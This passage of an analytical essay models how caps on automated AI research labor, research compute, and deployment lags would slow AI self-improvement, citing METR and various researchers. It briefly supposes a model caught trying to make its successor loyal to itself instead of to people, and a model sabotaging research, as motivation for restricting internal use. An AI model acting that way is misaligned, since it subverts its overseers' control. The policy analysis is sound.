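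A labor cap could have prevented more than 44% of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic added research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without the AI labor, it would have had little reason to add the chips, and the contributions of both labor and compute would have disappeared. For example, suppose AI doubles labor and the company responds by doubling research compute, which doubles the speed of software progress. A cap that prevented the increase in labor would have kept progress at its original speed. If the cap comes later and the company keeps using the extra chips for experiments, progress is still 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast as it was originally.

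A limit that kept research compute on its old path would leave progress 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast, because researchers would still have their AI systems. Tadepalli concludes that his result favors rules that restrict research compute, and it does show that such a rule would have had a large effect. But it doesn't support the claim that a labor cap would do nothing, because chips are useful in his model only if researchers have ideas worth testing on them.

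The conclusion changes if Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a different loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI. If sales paid for the extra experiments, and the company would have run them even if its staff had no help from AI, a cap on automated research labor would not have removed compute's contribution to the acceleration.

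### How much uplift it takes to double progress

An estimate of how much more productive AI must make researchers to double overall progress is also, in effect, an estimate of how tightly compute limits research. If doubling progress takes N times the labor, with no extra compute, the exponent on labor is ln 2 / ln N. At a company where compute hardly mattered, N would be 2 and the exponent would be 1. The more compute limits research, the larger N is.

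| Source of the estimate | Staff uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent on labor | Exponent if software progress has to triple | Slowdown from the loose cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | 5 times | 0.43 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| AI Futures model | 8 times | 0.33 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, implied by its statements in April 2026 | roughly 40 times | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

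The last column uses the third column to calculate how much the loose cap, which holds labor at 10 times today's level instead of 100, would slow research. With Anthropic's implied exponent, the cap slows research by a factor of only 1.5, which is closer to what people mean when they call a cap irrelevant. That exponent is lower than any of those from Ho and Whitfill's spending shares, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.41 for labor.

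None of these numbers was measured. Kwa gets 3.5 from an exponent of 0.55, which Greenblatt suggested, but Greenblatt's own threshold of 5 implies an exponent of 0.43.

The sources may also define progress differently. If they mean software progress alone, the third column is right. If they mean overall model improvement, which comes partly from bigger training runs, software progress has to more than double, as it does in Cotra's first step. The fourth column shows the exponents if it has to triple. Anthropic's implied exponent rises from 0.19 to 0.30, and Kwa's to an implausible 0.88. Different definitions could therefore explain a good part of the apparent disagreement about compute.

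METR's doubling could narrow the range of exponents, but we don't know how much labor increased. If the staff's figure of 12 is taken literally, an exponent of 0.19 implies that progress became 1.6 times as fast, and an exponent of 0.55 implies nearly 4 times. A doubling falls between the two and implies an exponent of about 0.28. If the true uplift was 3.5, however, the same doubling implies 0.55. In both cases, the exponent is lower if research compute grew faster than its old trend, because labor then produced only part of the doubling.

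Kwa also points out that a threshold counting only AI's contribution can miss much of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's exponents, 3.5 times the labor and eight times the compute would make research about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution alone would only just double its speed.

### Surveys, lines of code and a fixed task

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them, and the answers have risen steeply. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, heavy users reported a median multiplier of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a LessWrong thread by wunan. The median was 4 in March 2026, and the informal figure of 12 came that autumn.

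These reports probably exaggerate. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the survey covered only 16 people. Greenblatt thought the fourfold figure was very unlikely to amount to four times the serial labor.

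Controlled trials may instead understate how much AI helps. METR began a larger one in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to decline.

Kwa tries to avoid both problems by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

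This result hardly depends on how easily coding can replace a researcher's other work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have moved most of their time to other tasks, and AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them still to produce eight times the code. If they are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would now be coding almost all the time, and AI need only have made it 4.2 times as fast. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second. (This elasticity is between two kinds of labor, so it reveals nothing about labor and compute.)

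The eightfold increase is less reliable than the calculation based on it. AI systems may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers may be writing tools they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa also considers whether people now spend more time coding because they enjoy it. If AI-written code were 1.83 times as long as human code, a rough figure from METR's early trial, the uplift would fall to around 2. If all the other work became 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would instead rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate in July, before the period METR studied had ended, was about 2.5 for coding agents alone. That is much closer to what Tadepalli's account requires than to Cotra's tenfold increase.

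METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant an AI model, because developers are reluctant to work without one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to minimize the running time of a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

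The researchers assigned the models at random, so the pilot is better evidence than a survey for the claim that newer models make research labor more productive. But it covers only one task, which suits AI because the goal is clear and the participant can check each attempt by timing it. It also compares two models rather than AI with no AI, and it counts active human time but not the time or chips that experiments need. How much the gain would speed up progress depends on the exponent on labor. If the same gain applied to all research labor, progress would become 1.38 times as fast with Kwa's exponent of 0.55, but only 1.12 times as fast with the 0.19 that Anthropic implied.

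### Three explanations for the same speedup

A single year of faster progress isn't enough to separate the effects of labor and experiment compute if both grew faster than before. Under any CES function, when labor and compute both grow 2.5-fold, research effort also grows 2.5-fold, whether the two are near-perfect complements or easy substitutes. So if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic increased both by the same factor, its acceleration provides no information about σ.

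The next table gives three explanations for a 2.5-fold speedup in software progress, all with equal weights. The first follows Cotra and the other two follow Tadepalli, with different values of σ. The fourth column shows how much a cap would slow progress if it removed the extra labor but left the experiment compute in place. The last column shows how much a cap would slow progress if it instead prevented a further tenfold increase in labor, again without changing compute.

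| Explanation | Labor relative to old trend | Experiment compute relative to old trend | Slowdown from removing the extra labor | Slowdown from preventing ten times more labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labor alone, σ = 1 | 6.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| More labor and compute, σ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| More labor and compute, σ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.8 |

Labor matters in all three cases. Even when labor and compute are strong complements, a company that has expanded its experiments needs the people or AI systems to run them, and removing the extra labor would reduce its speed by over 40%. The cases differ more about future progress. The same past acceleration is compatible with a cap that cuts later progress to less than a third and with one that cuts it to a little over half. If labor alone kept growing after that, the gap would widen, because progress at σ = 0.5 is already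 approaching its ceiling.

The public evidence also cannot show whether the algorithms improved or only their benchmark scores did. METR bases its estimate on benchmarks, and warns that Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them and that the link between scores and wider real-world ability is uncertain. The old rate may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

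To tell the three explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how much compute Anthropic's researchers had for experiments in October 2025 and October 2026, not counting training runs and the chips that ran their agents. METR, which saw more of the company's data than any other outsider, published no such figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', so one of them may be able to get the figures.

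## Capping research labor compared with capping research compute

Knowing how Anthropic divides its research chips between experiments and automated researchers would also help predict what a labor cap would do there. Both run on the same hardware, so a company that has to switch off automated researchers can run more experiments instead, a possibility the fixed-compute examples left out. A research-compute cap limits the share or amount of computing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. It covers both uses, so moving chips from one to the other doesn't weaken the cap.

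### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and no human staff. Each unit can either run experiments or run automated researchers that supply one unit of labor. With equal weights in the CES formula, the company does best by using 50 units for each purpose, which gives an output of 50 at every value of σ.

Now suppose a labor cap limits the automated researchers to 10 units, and the company moves the other 40 to experiments. K is then 90 and L is 10:

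At σ = 0.5: Y = 1/(0.5/90 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.0556 = 18

Under Cobb-Douglas: Y = 90^0.5 × 10^0.5 = √900 = 30

At σ = 2.58: Y = (0.5 × 90^0.612 + 0.5 × 10^0.612)^1.633 = 9.9^1.633 = 42

If a research-compute cap instead cuts the total to 20 units, the company splits them evenly and output is 10 for any value of σ, because dividing both inputs by five in the CES formula divides output by five.

| σ | Labor cap, freed chips idle | Labor cap, freed chips run experiments | Research compute cut to 20 | Total research compute that would match the labor cap |
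|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 18 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.71 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| 0.83 | 21 | 27 | 10 | 53 |
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 2.58 | 27 | 42 | 10 | 85 |

Removing 80% of a company's research labor has much less effect than removing 80% of its research compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, the labor cap is equivalent to removing 40% of the company's research compute, and at σ = 2.58, only 15%.

Easy substitution between labor and experiments weakens the labor cap here, but it strengthened the loose cap in the fixed-compute example. That cap prevented a huge increase in labor that used no chips, and the labor was most valuable when it could replace experiments. Here, the company starts with a balance of labor and experiments, and the cap pushes labor below it, so the company loses less when experiments can easily replace labor. The company also gains more from using the freed chips when substitution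 is easier, with output rising by 8% at σ = 0.5, 34% under Cobb-Douglas and 56% at σ = 2.58.

To reduce output to 10, a labor cap would have to limit automated researchers to 5.3 units at σ = 0.5 and to about 1 unit under Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 2.58, even a complete ban on automated researchers would leave output at 32, which is implausible.

Giving experiments more weight also weakens the labor cap. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, the company would start with 67 units for experiments and 33 for agents. Limiting agents to 10 units would leave 82% of its output under Cobb-Douglas, compared with 60% at equal weights. The research-compute cap would still leave 20%.

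### When each chip runs more researchers

The example covers a single moment. As algorithms improve, each chip can run more automated researchers, so a fixed cap on labor becomes more restrictive. The next table shows how many times slower research would be under each cap. The labor cap always allows 10 units of labor, which require 10 units of compute at first, then 1, then 0.1. Without a cap, the company divides its chips in the best way for each case.

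| Researchers per chip (multiple of today's) | Labor cap, σ = 0.5 | Labor cap, σ = 1 | Labor cap, σ = 2.58 | Research-compute cap, any σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 16 | 70 | 5 |

By the last row, the effects are in the same order as in the fixed-compute example, with the largest where substitution is easiest. The labor cap also now has a larger effect than the research-compute cap at every value of σ.

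A cap breaks the self-improvement loop only if it limits labor itself and not the chips that agents run on. If agents may use a fixed 10 units of compute, the slowdown under Cobb-Douglas stays at 1.7. A cap on research compute also slows the loop without breaking it.

### Adding the human staff

Human researchers don't need chips to think, so neither cap directly limits their labor. The table shows how much of its output a company keeps under each cap, assuming that human labor is a perfect substitute for the agents' labor and, as before, that one unit of compute runs one unit of automated labor.

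| Human labor | Output without a cap | Left by the labor cap, σ = 0.5 | Left by the labor cap, σ = 1 | Left by the labor cap, σ = 2.58 | Left by the research-compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50 | 36% | 60% | 85% | 20% |
| 10 units | 55 | 60% | 77% | 91% | 27% |
| 50 units | 75 | 96% | 98% | 99% | 38–45% |

With 10 units of human labor, for instance, the uncapped company uses 55 units of compute for experiments and 45 for agents, so its total labor is also 55. A labor cap leaves it with 90 units of compute for experiments and 20 of labor, while a research-compute cap leaves 15 of each.

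Human researchers reduce the effect of both caps, but especially the labor cap. In the last row, the uncapped company runs only 25 units of agents, so a cap of 10 removes little labor. The research-compute cap still removes most of the experiments, leaving the company with more staff than it can keep busy.

In the middle row, AI and people together supply 5.5 times as much labor as the people alone, and in the last row 1.5 times as much. Cotra's tenfold estimate for Anthropic falls between the first two rows. Tadepalli implies a two- to threefold increase, which falls between the last two. He credits much of the acceleration to research compute and favors restricting that compute. On either estimate, limiting research compute would slow Anthropic more today than cutting its agents by the same percentage.

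### Caps on the share of compute

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published several proposals of this kind. Its *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing the automation of AI development. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. About 5% would remain for making models more capable, including training, experiments and automated researchers. Companies would have to publish their safety research because it can also improve capabilities, and they have less reason to fund improvements that competitors can copy.

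To estimate the effect, the AI Futures Project assumed that the rule starts once AI has fully automated software engineering. It also assumed that the safety research would add as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute, so the rule works like a cap of about 10%.

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler rule, a ceiling on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. In their hypothetical example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and the share for customers rises from about a fifth to about half.

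Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The AI Futures Project makes its policy forecasts with the AI Futures Model, in which labor and experiment compute are complements. In such a model, cutting a company's research compute slows progress because the company runs fewer experiments, runs fewer automated researchers and trains its next models with less compute. But the company keeps its existing models and algorithms, so it doesn't fall back to an earlier level of capability.

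A rough calculation, separate from that model, shows why a year is plausible. Reducing capability research from 66% of compute, its share in Dean and Larsen's example, to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, its research compute returns to the old level after 15 months. If total compute grows four- or fivefold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, this takes 11 to 13 months. Research compute then keeps growing at the old rate, about a year behind where it would have been. The delay to progress could be shorter, because the company keeps its staff and software, or longer, because slower software progress also means weaker automated researchers.

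*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* supports the distinction between a one-time cut and slower growth. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. A share cap lowers the level of research compute but not its later growth rate, so in this model it would delay progress without permanently slowing it. Permanently slowing progress would require a permitted share that keeps falling or a cap set at a fixed amount. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests, as one possible stopgap, limiting capability research to 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, or to zero.

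The strongest evidence against relying on compute caps is that many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only small experiments. A company under a cap could drop its large experiments and keep most of the small ones. The cap would then slow its research less than the CES formula predicts, unless the large experiments produce most of the progress.

Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks a US-only rule couldn't safely add much more time, because China would catch up within about a year if American companies stopped.

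### Letting only older or weaker models do AI research

Other proposals would restrict the models that do the research rather than the chips. A deployment lag lets a company use a model for AI research only after a set time has passed. A deployment freeze permanently excludes models above a chosen level of capability from that research. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either the compute requirements or a nine-month lag. Westover suggests a six-month lag, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

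Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for legislation that sets speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, but rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposed waiting period, which would start at 60 to 90 days and which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has also promised to try a 14-day wait for each of its own models that advances the frontier.

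All these rules cap research labor mainly by limiting its quality. A freeze comes closest to holding labor constant. If the company can't use better models, the self-improvement loop can continue only by making the permitted ones run more efficiently or by adding chips. A lag lets research labor keep improving, but only after a delay, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the time one improvement takes to help produce the next. Progress could still accelerate for a long time, but it could no longer reach infinity at a finite date unless φ is above 1.

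The effect of a lag depends on how quickly models are improving, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one when progress is slow but far behind when progress is fast. The table shows how long software takes to double under a nine-month lag and under a cap that cuts research compute to a fifth. It uses the growth equation with σ = 1, equal weights, φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and almost no human labor.

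| Doubling time with no rule | With a nine-month lag | With a fifth of the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.7 months | 32 months |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| 1 month | 2.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 1 week | 5.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

In the third row, for example, software doubles about four times during the nine-month wait. The chips therefore run about a fifteenth as many automated researchers as the newest algorithms would allow. With an exponent of 0.3 on labor, that makes progress about 2.3 times slower (15^0.3).

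The compute cap multiplies every doubling time by 2.6, so it adds 20 months to a doubling that would have taken a year but only 11 days to one that would have taken a week. The lag adds between one and two months in every row, so it slows progress more than the cap does once software would otherwise double in less than about three weeks. In the AI Futures Project's own modeling, progress was likewise faster under a lag than under the compute requirements at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels.

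At σ = 0.5, a lag would lose much of this advantage, because labor would already be plentiful compared with experiments and reducing it would hardly matter. It would lose less if the older models also had worse research taste, since choosing experiments well remains valuable when chips are scarce.

METR's fixed-task pilot gives a rough idea of how much a lag in the models researchers use would slow research at present. With Kwa's exponent on labor, a rule that sent researchers back from Claude Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.6 would make research about 1.4 times slower. The slowdown would be smaller if human judgment still limited most projects.

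### The estimates for waiting periods

Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much the shorter waits, of 60 to 90 days, would delay two milestones: AI that matches top human researchers and fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland generously assumed that the waits start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

That wait would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force until the second milestone, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. So the delay is roughly one waiting period at the first milestone and nearly two at the second, which is consistent with the rule mattering more as progress speeds up. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

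A company waiting to use its newest model can go on doing research with the previous one, so the delays don't simply add up with every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate and supposes that the critical stage takes six more generations of Claude. Even if each wait delayed research by the full two weeks, the total would be only 12 weeks. The promise may still be useful as practice, because a company that has never kept a new model out of its own research will find out what this involves. Lifland values the promise partly for that reason.

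These figures compare a severe compute cap with a mild lag, so they don't show that caps work better. The cap that gains about a year removes roughly three quarters of research compute in Dean and Larsen's example, while the lag is 60 to 90 days. A fair comparison would use a cap and a lag that burden the companies or their customers equally.

Delaying only the training of new models slows progress much less than capping either research labor or research compute. Lifland estimates that pausing a pretraining run for six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the delay. The company can use those six weeks to find better algorithms and then train a better model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that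 algorithms a company can't yet use would accumulate, and could be stolen during the pause or cause a burst of progress when training resumes. The small estimated delay is also evidence against the idea that training compute alone sets the pace of progress, since a six-week pause would then cause a delay of about six weeks.

### The case for restricting internal use

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger thinks it is better to block companies from using certain models internally than to move their compute elsewhere. Lifland and Dean write in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) that he argues this mostly for a system in which what a company may do depends on risk assessments.

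The main advantage of restricting companies' internal use of AI models is that it can target the danger directly. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. A compute cap would slow the model's work but leave the model in place, while a block on internal use would remove it until the company had a fix. The AI Futures Project made this argument in August, and added that companies would have a reason to choose safer methods, even less efficient ones, because lower risk would let them go faster.

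Requiring a lag before companies can use new models for their own AI research has some of these advantages, without needing a risk assessment for every model. It delays the first use of a model capable of sabotaging that research. If companies release models to the public during the lag, outsiders also have time to find problems. A lag has a larger effect when progress is fast, so someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can accept one, expecting it to make little difference.

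Timing is another reason to prefer restrictions on internal use. A constant compute cap adds most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. If the US can spare only about a year in total, months used early won't be available at the critical stage.

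### The case for capping compute

A compute cap takes effect as soon as the company has moved its chips. It doesn't require anyone to predict when models will become dangerous or to identify the first one that does. It also works at every value of σ, which is a considerable advantage because published estimates disagree about whether labor and compute are complements or substitutes.

Westover compares waiting for evidence of danger to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, assessors would probably approve dangerous models based on disputed judgments. Blocking a model also doesn't protect the algorithms the company has already discovered, which others could steal and use.

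These are good reasons not to rely on risk assessments alone. They count for less against a lag that applies automatically to every model, and Westover himself includes one among his stopgaps. Enforcing a lag would require much of the same monitoring as enforcing a compute cap. Auditors would need to know which models a company uses, and Lifland points out that they would also have to account for all the company's chips, to be sure that none were running a newer model for research.

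Lifland and Dean rate compute caps as about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and say they could well change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because the cap would slow research immediately and the lag or freeze would have more effect later. They consider the difference small enough that, if one rule turned out to be much easier to pass, supporters should concentrate on it.

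The shared-chip example supports using both limits together. A restriction on automated researchers alone frees chips for experiments, and a compute cap alone lets a company run ever better researchers on its remaining chips. Together, the rules prevent a company from catching up in either way. In the nine-month-lag example, a company whose software would otherwise double every month would take 2.6 months per doubling under the compute cap alone, 2.3 under the lag alone, and about 4.1 under both.

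### Where the chips go, and what happens when a cap ends

A cap on research compute forces the company to find another use for the freed chips, such as serving customers or doing safety research, whereas a cap on research labor leaves them in capability research. Moving the chips to other uses could matter as much as the slowdown the cap causes.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who can take compute for safety research either from customers or from capability research. In one baseline case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. In a case that starts at 25%, the same approach lowers the chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage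 point in either case.

If that is right, extra safety research brings most of the benefit and slower capability research adds little. But Gan's model rules out long delays from the start, because the regulator has to meet a deadline for every level of capability and keep customers' loss of services within a limit. The result also depends on the assumption that more compute reliably makes safety research more productive. Someone who, like Lifland, expects safety research to need many years of human thought has reason to place a higher value on delay than the model assigns to it.

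The unused research capacity also creates a risk. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticizes an AI Futures Project plan under which the US and China would hold back software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. If the agreement collapsed, that compute could fuel an intelligence explosion.

How much research output jumps when a cap ends depends on how the rule defines the limit. Suppose the company with 100 units grows to 1,000 while a cap is in force. If the cap had limited research to a fifth of the company's compute, output would jump fivefold when it ended, from 100 to 500. If it had limited research to a fixed 20 units, output would jump fiftyfold, from 10 to 500. A labor cap of 10 units would produce a fivefold jump under Cobb-Douglas and a 25-fold jump at σ = 0.5, where the company would have had far more experiments than its researchers could use. A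 fixed limit therefore slows research the most while it lasts and is the most dangerous to lift all at once, so a government that chose one would need a way to relax it in stages.
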